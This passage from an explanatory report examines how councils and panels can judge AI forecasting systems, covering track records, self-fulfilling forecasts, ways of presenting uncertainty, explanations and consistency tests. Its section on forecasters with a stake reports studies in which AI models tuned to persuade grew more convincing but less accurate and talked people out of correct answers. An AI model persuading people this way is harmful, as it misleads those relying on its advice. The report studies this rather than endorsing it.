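The same problem affects forecasts of catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a dashboard that shows several AI models' weekly estimates of the chances of catastrophic events. The institute calls automated forecasting a promising supplement to asking people, partly because of the best models' results on ForecastBench. But nobody has a comparable set of resolved questions about catastrophes.

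Forecasts of AI progress show that forecasters with a good general record can fail on something new. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Only one of these seven mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize, had been solved. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI settled the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of computer code, and Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians verified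 it with several proof-checking programs.

One miss is compatible with perfect calibration, even with a Brier score of 0.90, but it is still evidence against the forecasters. Suppose a listener had been 90% sure that the forecast of 5% was about right, and had thought there was a 10% chance that the true figure was 40%. The result is eight times as likely if the true figure was 40%, so the listener's confidence in the 5% should fall from 90% to 53%. That large fall is a reason to doubt the forecasters' grasp of AI and mathematics, but hardly a reason to doubt their forecasts of elections or rivers. The second proof does not double the evidence, because both surprises probably came from the same underestimate of what AI could do.

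A run of errors in the same direction is more informative. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute gathered forecasts from 169 superforecasters and subject experts. On the 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but both underestimated AI progress and overestimated improvements in climate technology. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, adds that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and that the companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054.

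A lay body cannot correct for this simply by assuming that AI will always move faster than forecasters expect. Todd notes that most forecasters rightly expected little effect on economic growth and employment so far. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress, overestimated the pace. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found that the quantities they had predicted were moving at about 65% of the forecast pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that projections from benchmarks greatly overstate what AI does in practice. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, they imply AI can handle tasks 33 times as long as those it completes inside OpenAI.

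A good record in one subject also may not carry over to another. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay that correctly predicted chatbots and AI agents, and found that its technical forecasts held up while most of its political and cultural ones did not. Crowds of forecasters also do worse in some subjects than in others. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas.

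The exact wording of a forecast question matters too. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires an AI system "operating independently" and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal, and its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. The Riemann proof does not meet those terms, because Alpöge worked with Claude and released code instead of a traditional paper. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) asked experts about AI solving such a problem or substantially helping to solve one, and the median expert gave that a 60% chance by 2040. The Riemann proof clearly meets this description. A council should compare wordings too, because "the river overflows its banks" and "water reaches the care home" are different events.

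### When the forecast changes what happens

Nothing the county publishes will change how high the river rises. But suppose the company also forecasts whether anyone in the town will need rescuing. On Thursday it announces an 80% chance that someone will, everyone leaves, and on Saturday no one needs rescuing. The forecast's Brier score is 0.64, which makes it look badly wrong, although the warning may have saved lives.

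Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of this problem in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Because people respond to the model, the outcomes depend on which model the developer chooses, unlike in ordinary statistics. The developer therefore has to judge each model by its average error on the outcomes that follow from using it.

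A simple version of the town shows what this does to the scores. Suppose the chance that someone needs rescuing would be 80% without a warning, and that a higher forecast persuades more people to leave:

actual chance = 80% × (1 − 0.9 × forecast)

A forecast of 80% then lowers the actual chance to about 22%. If the company repeats this warning on many similar nights, its Brier score will average about 0.51, roughly twice as bad as always forecasting 50%. Its engineers conclude that the system overstates the risk and retrain it on the results. The new version forecasts 22%, hardly anyone leaves, and the actual chance climbs to 64%. Further retraining moves the actual chance to 34%, then 56%, and so on until the forecast and the actual chance agree at about 47%.

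Perdomo and colleagues call a model stable when retraining it on the outcomes it produces would leave it unchanged. They prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if people's responses are mild enough and the error measure is well behaved. Sharp responses can prevent this. If the whole town leaves whenever the forecast is 50% or more, and nobody leaves otherwise, no forecast can be right. Any forecast of 50% or more makes the chance zero, and any lower forecast makes it 80%.

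The stable forecast of 47% is calibrated, but it leaves the town worse off than the original "inaccurate" warning, under which the chance that someone needed rescuing was 22%. If the council rewarded the company for its score, the company would have an incentive to issue the forecast that makes the town less safe.

Some forecasts help to bring about what they predict. If a county forecasts that a village school will close for lack of pupils, parents may send their children elsewhere, causing it to close. The forecast then gets a good score, even if the school would have stayed open had the county not published it.

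The council can avoid part of the difficulty by scoring forecasts of things that people's reactions cannot change, such as the height of the river. For outcomes that reactions can change, it can ask for a forecast of what will happen if nobody responds. That forecast is more useful for deciding whether to issue a warning, but nobody can check it directly once people respond.

### Forecasters with something to gain

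The owner of a forecasting system may profit from the decision it informs. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports a start-up founder's claim that the company's AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. Winning bets are evidence of skill, but a company may also hold bets or shares whose value depends on what its customers do.

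A good score is weak protection against a company that distorts a forecast for its own benefit. Suppose the company behind the flood system has a stake in a levee builder. Its system estimates a 30% chance of a serious flood, but the company announces 80%. The forecast's expected Brier score rises from 0.21 to 0.46. Over 200 forecasts, the lie adds about 0.001 to the average, which nobody would notice beside the county's figure of 0.115. An honest company and one waiting for a forecast worth distorting could have identical records on the other 199. The council can learn more about the company's honesty from past forecasts that went against its interests, if there are any.

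A forecaster with an interest in the outcome can still be right. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies, who gain from excitement about AI, were only a little too optimistic about its progress, while superforecasters with no such interest expected much slower progress than occurred. The leaders knew what their companies were building and could help make their predictions come true, whereas an outside forecaster had to guess how much anyone would spend. For example, Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that OpenAI set about 10,000 AI agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million.

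If a forecasting system can argue, a company with a stake in the decision can use it to sway the council without falsifying the forecast. In the experiments by Jones, Wong and colleagues, AI advisers talked many people out of correct answers. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger study, which tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and changing its instructions raised it by as much as 27%. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. These conversations were about political opinions, so the figures do not carry over directly to a decision about a levee. But they show that a developer can make a system more convincing without making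 it better informed, and the council could not detect this from a record of Brier scores.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz's broader objection, in her book *Prophecy*, is that predictions can be exercises of power. Harford quotes her remark that the only sure way to know where someone will be tomorrow "is to make them be there". A prediction sounds like a description of the future, so people may obey it without noticing that somebody has made a choice for them. Suppose the county forecasts that a riverside street will be empty by 2040. In response, insurers withdraw, buyers stay away and the council stops repairing the river wall, so the street empties even though nobody voted to abandon it.

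The best reply is that refusing to forecast would not remove this power. The council has to decide about the wall anyway, and without a published forecast it will act on somebody's private guess, which residents cannot challenge. Scoring forecasts publicly can also weaken the powerful. Harford recalls that Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who studied superforecasters, first collected checkable predictions from eminent political and economic experts and found them barely better than those of "dart-throwing chimps".

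A good record is a convincing reason to trust river forecasts, because publishing them doesn't affect whether the river rises. It is less convincing when a forecast can help cause what it predicts. A forecast that a street will empty, for example, would score very well if it helped to empty the street. A council would do better to treat such a forecast as a proposal, and ask who would have to act for it to come true and whether the residents want them to.

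## How should uncertainty be put to people who are not statisticians?

A forecaster who wants a lay body to understand an 80% chance of a flood should write "80%". Many organisations prefer words. *Verbal probabilities* reports that they often see words as better at expressing vagueness and avoiding false precision. But if a county tells the flood panel that a flood is "likely", the nine members may each have a different number in mind without realising it.

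### What readers make of "very likely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gives words for probability fixed meanings in its reports. "Very likely" means a chance above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the words as intended. They gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences based on the 2007 report and asked what probability the report's authors had in mind. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also open the IPCC's table of meanings, and the rest saw a range of numbers beside the word in every sentence.

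Readers took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. When the sentences contained no numbers, the median reader took "very likely" to mean 86% and "very unlikely" to mean 33%. A quarter of the volunteers put "very likely" below 70%. The table of intended ranges, one click away, helped only a little. Putting numbers in the sentence helped more, cutting the share of interpretations outside the IPCC's ranges from 53% to 41%, but that is still a poor result for readers who had the intended range in front of them.

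Such differences can change a decision. If the flood panel should act at any chance of flooding above 10%, a member who reads "very unlikely" as 33% will vote to put up the barriers, while one who reads it as the IPCC does will vote to wait. They may then argue about money without realizing that they read the phrase differently.

Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, describes a later survey with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. It found the same pull towards the middle and the same benefit from adding numbers. Budescu also thinks the IPCC assigns the wrong ranges to its words. Ranges based on how people ordinarily use the words matched readers' interpretations about 40% of the time, compared with 26% for the official ones. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* shows that organisations also define the same word differently, with "likely"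 meaning 66–100% for the IPCC, 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority and 60–90% for NATO. A forecast can include a word for readers who find words easier, but it still needs the number.

### Salting the roads

Numbers might be clearer than words and still not improve decisions. LeClerc's dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), tested this with a game in which 304 students ran a road maintenance company. Each night they could salt the roads for $1,000 or leave them and pay $6,000 if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting therefore had the lower expected cost whenever the chance of freezing was above one sixth, or about 17%.

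Every student saw a forecast temperature, such as 35°F. One group saw nothing more. Another also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage, and another saw it as a frequency, such as "20 out of 100 days like this". The last group got a computer's recommendation to salt or not, which applied the 17% threshold. LeClerc scored each decision by its expected cost, so that lucky weather did not count, and compared it with the best possible decision. These are the results for students who began with the more accurate of two sets of forecasts:

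| Shown with the temperature | Extra cost per night | Trust in the forecasts (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $330 | 2.1 |
| Recommendation | $293 | 2.2 |
| Percentage | $223 | 2.6 |
| Frequency | $205 | 2.8 |

The difference between the percentage and frequency groups could be due to chance, but both groups made better decisions than the students who saw only a temperature. Their decisions also held up better when LeClerc doubled the forecast errors halfway through. However, students who started with the less accurate forecasts got no detectable benefit from either format, so early bad forecasts may remove the benefit.

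Nobody did well in absolute terms. The best possible decisions would have cost an average of $962 a night, and salting every night without reading the forecast would have cost $1,000. The students who were given frequencies spent about $1,167. They knew the chance of ice but hadn't been told that 17% was enough to justify salting. The flood panel should have its threshold printed beside the forecast, because 20% sounds low to anyone who hasn't worked out what a flood would cost.

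*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) examined false alarms. In LeClerc's account of the experiment, a computer recommended salting roads when the chance of freezing reached a threshold of 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. The best threshold was 20%. Lower thresholds produced more false alarms, which ranged from 53% to 68% of the computer's recommendations to salt, and trust fell as false alarms rose.

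Half of the students who received recommendations also saw the chance of freezing, and they trusted the forecasts more than the rest, followed the advice more often and saved about $50 a night in expected cost. Raising the computer's threshold from 20% to 30% to reduce false alarms made no detectable difference. At the highest rate of false alarms, seeing the probability barely affected whether students followed the advice. But it still helps people understand what a false alarm is. A panel that puts up barriers at 25% should expect three dry weekends out of four, and someone who has seen only the word "warning" may count each of them as a mistake.

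### Counting people and counting dots

Frequencies seem to help most when people have to combine several percentages. *Uncertain About Uncertainty* (Padilla, Powell and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which 79% of gynaecologists misjudged a patient's chance of having breast cancer. The doctors knew that 1% of women had the disease, that a mammogram was 90% accurate and that the false-positive rate was 9%.

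Counting makes the problem easier. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 9 of those test positive. Of the other 990, about 89 also test positive. So 9 of the about 98 women with a positive result, or about 9%, have cancer. After training in how to turn percentages into counts, 87% of the gynaecologists answered correctly. Some of the improvement may have come from the training rather than the format. A parole board told that a risk tool "catches 90% of reoffenders" would still be wise to ask for the counts.

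Dots can do the same for a forecast of a quantity. In a quantile dotplot, each dot stands for an equal share of the probability. The flood panel might see 20 dots, each representing a 5% chance, stacked along a scale of river heights, with a line marking the top of the bank. If 16 dots lie beyond the line, the chance of a flood is 80%. The members can also see whether most of those dots lie just over the bank or half a metre above it, which the 80% figure alone doesn't show. Padilla and colleagues report that people make better decisions with these plots than with error bars, smooth probability curves or descriptions in words.

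### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Giving a range mostly does not make officials look incompetent, though they often worry that it will. The best evidence comes from four online experiments with 4,249 people, which *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports. In the first, some participants read only an estimate that 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Others read the estimate with a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third group read it with a statement that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

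Across the four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 of a standard deviation, and a vague statement lowered it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people behind the number (a fall of 0.03), while the vague statement lowered it by 0.21. The researchers then tested a range in a live article on the BBC News website. Readers who saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1% thought the figure less certain, but trusted it and the statisticians as much as other readers did. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with COVID-19 figures and 10,519 people.

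A reader who took a number as exact can reasonably trust it a little less after learning that it isn't. The averages also combine opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites research in which 25–49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, and 8–20% took it as a sign of the reverse.

Other results showed that adding only the word "estimated" did not make a number seem any less certain. People also hardly distinguished wide ranges from narrow ones, even when one was four times as wide as the other, probably because they had nothing to compare them with. So if a county forecasts a river height of 2.1 to 2.9 metres and its range is usually half as wide, it should say so.

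These experiments dealt with present facts, but people already expect forecasts to be uncertain. LeClerc's students trusted the forecasts more when they included a probability, so there is even less reason to hide uncertainty from a flood panel.

### Confidence that readers cannot see

An AI system's prose can hide its uncertainty. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of that uncertainty readers recognize. Participants read a question, a language model's answer and its explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability that the model had assigned internally to its answer, which participants did not see.

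The researchers then asked how often a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities scored 75–78%, but the readers' estimates scored only 59–60%. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but the models' explanations conveyed little of it. On multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated the models' accuracy.

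Longer explanations made this worse in a second set of experiments, where participants saw a long explanation, a short one or a bare statement of about nine words, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." People were more confident that the answer was right when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A panel that asks an AI system to explain its 80% forecast more fully may become more convinced without learning anything about whether to believe it.

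Readers responded sensibly to plain statements of doubt. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" matched the model's internal confidence, readers gave better calibrated estimates and were better able to separate right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers did not become more accurate, because they knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. A flood panel can respond to doubt without a better forecast, by buying more sandbags.

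The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, which are now old, and newer ones may express doubt better. The effect of length seems more likely to last because it comes from the readers.

### Does calibrating the number change what people do?

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) found that calibrating a neural network's probabilities did not make people trust its forecasts more or follow them more closely in their decisions. In one experiment, 150 people saw rain forecasts and said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people played bank officers who had to approve or refuse loans. In both, some people saw the raw probabilities and others saw calibrated ones. For rain, calibration cut the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often it rained from about 9 percentage points to less than 1.

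Calibration can still be useful. The experiment measured how closely people followed the number they saw, and if calibration makes that number more accurate, following it just as closely is an improvement. Each version also had only 30 or 35 participants, who saw 20 forecasts each, so a small effect could have gone undetected.

Another group saw probabilities that the researchers had calibrated and then distorted on purpose. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose under risk, a stated probability p affects a decision as if it were

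w(p) = p^γ ÷ [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.71, an estimate for Americans, a stated 80% influences decisions as much as 68% should, and a stated 5% as much as about 11% should. Nizri and colleagues roughly reversed the formula so that the displayed number would have the influence the true probability deserved. An exact reversal would display 80% as about 91%. In both experiments, people's decisions followed these adjusted forecasts more closely than the calibrated ones.

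*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) found that the opposite distortion can be useful. In the experiment, 300 novices judged the probability that a white blood cell was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They practised with the correct answers, then with an AI that was 94% accurate, and then took a test alone. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. A second saw calibrated probabilities, mostly close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

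Only the group with the overcautious AI became better calibrated. Its calibration error, the average squared gap between the probabilities people gave and how often they were right to expect a blast, fell from about 0.063 to 0.041. At first, the novices classified only about 70% of the cells correctly, yet almost half of their answers were 10% or lower, or 90% or higher. The overcautious AI made its group's answers less extreme in general but did not teach the group which cells deserved more doubt. All three groups improved about equally at classifying cells.

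### The honest number and the effective number

Both experiments suggest that people do not always respond best to the best-calibrated number, but they support opposite changes to it. A display meant to make people act on the forecast should show a more extreme number, and one meant to correct novices' overconfidence should show a less extreme one. Whoever runs the display would first have to decide which effect the panel needs.

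The more basic problem is that an adjusted number is no longer the actual probability, and it will mislead anyone who uses it as one. Suppose the true chance of a flood is 15%. Reversing the formula exactly would display it as about 8.5%, so a panel with a threshold of 10% would wait when it should act. If the true chance is 80% and the threshold is 90%, the display would show 91%, and the panel would spend £450,000 on measures that aren't worth the money. Although the adjustment helps members who go by feel, it harms those who do the arithmetic. It also distorts the track record, and the panel can't properly combine a distorted number with its own evidence.

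Severity may also influence the warnings human forecasters give. *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* studied weather forecasters in Southeast Asia. Those in Indonesia and Vietnam gave higher warnings one day ahead if their warning two days earlier had been for a severe impact rather than a minor one, even when the current impact and likelihood were the same. This may be partly reasonable, since an earlier forecast still carries some information. But if a forecaster raises the stated likelihood because the damage would be severe, a panel that has already accounted for that damage in its threshold for acting will count it twice.

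*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* argues that the calibrated probability should stay available and that the purpose of any altered version should be stated openly. An altered version is acceptable in a training session, where the panel is not deciding whether to move a care home. On the night of a decision, the panel should get the calibrated probability, and the county can help members respond to it by adding the threshold, a count or a row of dots.

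### Doubt about the river and doubt about the system

Even if a forecast of an 80% chance of flooding is exactly right, there is a 20% chance that the river stays within its banks. The panel may also doubt whether the system is any good, which the 80% doesn't measure. Padilla and colleagues call the first kind of uncertainty direct and the second indirect. They asked people to decide whether to send aid to alpaca farmers in Peru, using dotplots of the night's lowest temperature and a note that the forecaster's confidence was low, medium or high. People became more cautious when the dots were more spread out and when the forecaster was less confident.

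People can handle both, but "low confidence" leaves them to guess how much more cautious to be. *On the reliability of seasonal climate forecasts* uses a more specific scale, with five categories based on how well earlier forecasts did. It finds examples of all five in a single European forecasting system, depending on the region and the type of weather.

A flood panel can have something more exact still if the county has kept a record. The forecast could read: "80%; when this system has said 80%, it has been right 65 times in 100." This puts the doubt about the system on the same scale as the forecast. But "right" is a loose word for a probability, and a hurried reader might apply the 65% to the forecasts of 5% as well. A fuller version avoids both problems:

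> The system gives an 80% chance that the river will overflow its banks by Saturday night. It has given 80% on 100 earlier occasions, and the river overflowed on 65 of them. It has no information about the tree under the bridge.

The panel should now start from about 65% rather than a compromise between 65% and 80%. If its threshold is 75%, the second sentence changes the decision. The panel also needs the number of occasions, because 65 floods in 100 suggest that the system overstates the risk, while 13 in 20 could still fit a true rate of 80%.

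The third sentence covers a doubt that the record can't measure, and the members have to allow for the tree themselves.

The county could instead correct the display and show 65% from the start. This would be honest, unlike the change from 80% to 91%, because it adjusts the number to match what the river has done rather than how readers react. The county would have to tell the panel about the correction, or a member who remembered the forecast's old record might lower the number a second time.

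## Which disclosures help people who cannot inspect the system?

A county that corrects its flood forecasts has to tell the panel that it does so, and it could disclose much more. People often ask how the system reached its number. In 2019, two groups of British citizens spent five days considering how much accuracy they would give up to get an explanation.

### What the citizens' juries chose

The two citizens' juries met in Manchester and Coventry, with 18 people on each. After hearing expert witnesses, the jurors chose among three imaginary AI systems in each of four situations, as van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) describe in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*. The more accurate a system was, the less explanation came with it. The 36 jurors voted as follows:

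| | Full explanation, less accurate than a human expert | Partial explanation, as accurate as an expert | No explanation, more accurate than an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0% | 14% | 86% |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 3% | 6% | 92% |
| Choosing job applicants | 19% | 56% | 25% |
| Criminal justice | 42% | 36% | 22% |

The jurors' reasons were mostly about what the person affected could do with an explanation. They thought a stroke patient needs the right treatment quickly. On kidney transplants, one group wrote, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won." But a rejected job applicant could use an explanation to do better next time, and an offender could learn what to work on. Jurors also thought that data about applicants and offenders were more likely to be biased, and that explanations would help people notice and challenge the bias. Some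 doubted that a computer could predict reoffending at all.

By this reasoning, a flood forecast belongs in the same category as the stroke diagnosis, because it does not judge a person who could use an explanation to appeal or improve. A prisoner facing a parole board has a much stronger claim to an explanation.

The witnesses may have influenced the votes. In the medical cases, they included a patient waiting for a kidney, while in the other cases they were people who would use the system, such as recruitment staff. The organisers also told the jurors how accurate each system was. A real panel has to find out how accurate a system is, so the 92% vote should not be read as support for an opaque system when only the vendor vouches for its accuracy.

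Surveys show a similar preference for accuracy. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people. Respondents thought explanations were important for most uses of AI, especially parole, and still wanted them when a system was 90% accurate. When they had to trade explanations against accuracy on a sliding scale, they mildly favoured accuracy, by about a quarter of a standard deviation from neutral in a representative sample of 1,344 Americans. The preference was slightly stronger when the stakes were high. Stakes can't explain the juries' votes, though, because a stroke and a criminal charge are both serious.

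### Do explanations improve decisions?

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. They asked 27 students to find the missing panel in visual patterns. The students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then either a written explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had most influenced that answer. They could change their answer at each step.

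The students got 37.0% of the puzzles right on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. Adding an explanation did not improve their accuracy, which was 48.8%, but it raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5. Seeing the answer alone had barely changed their confidence. A study of 27 people could easily miss a small benefit, but a second experiment with 100 people also found no detectable gain in accuracy from adding explanations.

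Explanations did help with verbal logic questions from the American law school admission test. Cohen and colleagues chose ten questions, six of which the AI had answered correctly. People who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5% right, while those who also saw its written explanations got 72.5% right, more than the AI's 60%. The group that saw explanations also corrected more of the AI's errors (47.5% against 27.5%). Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument is easier to apply to a verbal problem than to a visual one, although the experiments also used different AI models.

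Earlier work helps explain the mixed results. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes and found that explanations could reduce over-reliance when they made the AI's answer easier to check. For example, someone reading a logic question can check each step of an explanation against the text.

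A panel can check some of the facts behind a forecast of an 80% chance of a flood on Thursday, even though nobody can check the probability directly. If the explanation includes "the water at the bridge stands at 1.9 metres", a farmer who has just walked past can say whether that is true. The panel would do better to ask for a short list of such facts than for a persuasive paragraph.

### Warning people about a system's limits

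A vendor can also tell people where its system goes wrong. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 418 UK adults. Each person saw 15 pictures of skin lesions with an AI's score for the likelihood of melanoma, and rated how much they trusted each prediction and how accurate they thought it was. Beforehand, one group saw no examples of the AI's predictions, while three others saw confident examples, unconfident examples or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction.

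The warning had small and inconsistent effects. People who received it rated individual predictions somewhat differently from people who saw no examples, but not detectably differently from people who saw the same kinds of examples without the warning. The warning had no clear effect on answers to a general questionnaire about trust in the system.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the briefing. Differences among the five sets of cases accounted for about 31% of the variation in the gap between people's trust and the AI's actual performance, while the briefing accounted for about 3%. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the AI performed better on some sets than on others, so the gap would have varied even if everyone had reported the same trust. The sets accounted for about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, and the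 briefing for about 5%.

People's trust also did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. This is unsurprising because nobody told them which lesions were cancerous. The students in Jones, Wong and colleagues' experiments could not learn without answers either.

A disclosure would probably be more useful to a flood panel if it named a condition that the members can recognise and what follows from it, such as "when debris blocks the bridge, the river floods more often than the system forecasts". The panel cannot act on a warning that "the system can make mistakes".

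### Facts that need no technical skill

The county could print a note like this beside the forecast:

> The county asked, "Will the river overflow its banks at the town bridge before midnight on Saturday?" The system produced five estimates at noon on Thursday: 71%, 78%, 80%, 84% and 87%. The forecast is their average, 80%. The system had river readings up to 11 a.m. and the national weather service's flood forecast of 75%. The county paid for the forecast, and the company that made it does not sell barriers.

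The panel can use all of this without knowing how the system works. If heavy rain began at two o'clock, for example, the members have information that the system lacked, and somebody should run it again. Researchers have to allow for such gaps too. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compares language models with a betting market, using the market's price from around the date each model's training ended. The closing price would have been an unfair standard because it reflected later news.

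The note includes the weather service's 75% because the system had already seen it, so that figure is not independent support for the 80%. AI forecasters often depend on other forecasts in this way. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, compared four systems that had all seen the market price. On questions with a market, the price alone scored 81.5 on the Brier Index, where higher is better. The best system scored 83.8, a difference that could be due to chance.

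A separate forecast can be valuable even if it is the less accurate of the two. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that was slightly less accurate than the prices on a set of busy markets. Combining the two, with about a third of the weight on the system, was more accurate than using either alone. A panel that wants this benefit should ask for a forecast made without access to the other one.

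The exact question shows whether the forecast is about the town bridge or another stretch of river, and whether the wording favoured a particular answer. *FramingQA* (2026) tested nine fairly small, openly available language models on law, medicine, finance and simulated robots, and found that a model could be accurate on each wording of a question and still change its answers between wordings. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), however, found that changing the prompt did not upset the calibration of most of the models it tested. Still, it is easy to avoid leading questions such as "Why is a flood likely this weekend, and how likely is it?"

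The number of runs matters because an AI system that searches the web may find different pages each time. Murphy had one system forecast five times whether the reference site WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. One run gave 28%, while the average of all five was 57%. WorldAtlas did not display the name in time. Only the 28% run properly accounted for the site's use of fixed map images, which somebody would have to edit by hand. A panel that saw all five runs could have asked about the maps.

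Runs usually differ less than that. On market questions, the standard deviation between runs was about 9 percentage points for one model, and 3 points when the system kept structured notes on its evidence. With a standard deviation of 9 points, the highest of five runs will typically be about 10 points above their long-run average, so a company could still turn 50% into 60% by choosing which run to show. Reporting the average avoids this, and Murphy found that averaging several runs also improved accuracy.

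The panel should also ask who paid for the forecast, because someone who wants a particular answer can order forecasts from several companies and publish only the one that gives it. Once the panel knows who paid, it can ask whether the payer has other forecasts that it has not seen, though it still won't know how many points to add to or subtract from the published one.

### Asking about an event and its opposite

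The panel can also run its own test on Thursday night, without waiting to see whether the river overflows. Suppose one member asks the system for the chance that the river will overflow by Saturday midnight and gets 60%. In a separate session, so that the system cannot match its earlier answer, another member asks for the chance that the river will *not* overflow by then and gets 50%. Exactly one of these things will happen, so the answers should add up to 100%. They add up to 110%, so at least one is wrong. If the system bought a bet on each outcome that paid £1 if it won, at prices of 60p and 50p to match its forecasts, it would spend £1.10 and get back only £1 whether or not the river overflowed.

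One answer puts the chance of a flood at 60% and the other implies 50%, but the conflict doesn't show which is wrong. It affects the decision only if the panel's threshold lies between 50% and 60%.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed such tests for AI systems whose answers people cannot verify. For example, a system that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. OpenAI's GPT-4, a leading model at the time, was inconsistent by more than 20 points on 11% of the pairs of opposite questions. The researchers also asked the older GPT-3.5 for bail decisions on 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, it refused bail but granted it when they made the suspect's criminal record worse. A parole board could try the same test on a risk tool.

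Newer models rarely fail the simplest checks. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models and found that probabilities that should add up to 100% typically came within two points of it. The models differed more on a test that splits a question into cases. Suppose a system says that the river gauge is 90% likely to be working, and that the chance of a flood is 80% if it is and 30% if it isn't. The overall chance must then be

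0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%

If the system says 60% when someone asks directly, but the figure calculated from its other answers is 75%, its answers conflict. For the two most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct and calculated answers differed by less than two percentage points on average. In every model, direct answers with a large conflict, like the one above, had an average error 2.2 to 4.8 times that of answers with almost none. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because when two answers are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. Potash could measure the errors because its test questions had exact answers, which real forecasts do not have.

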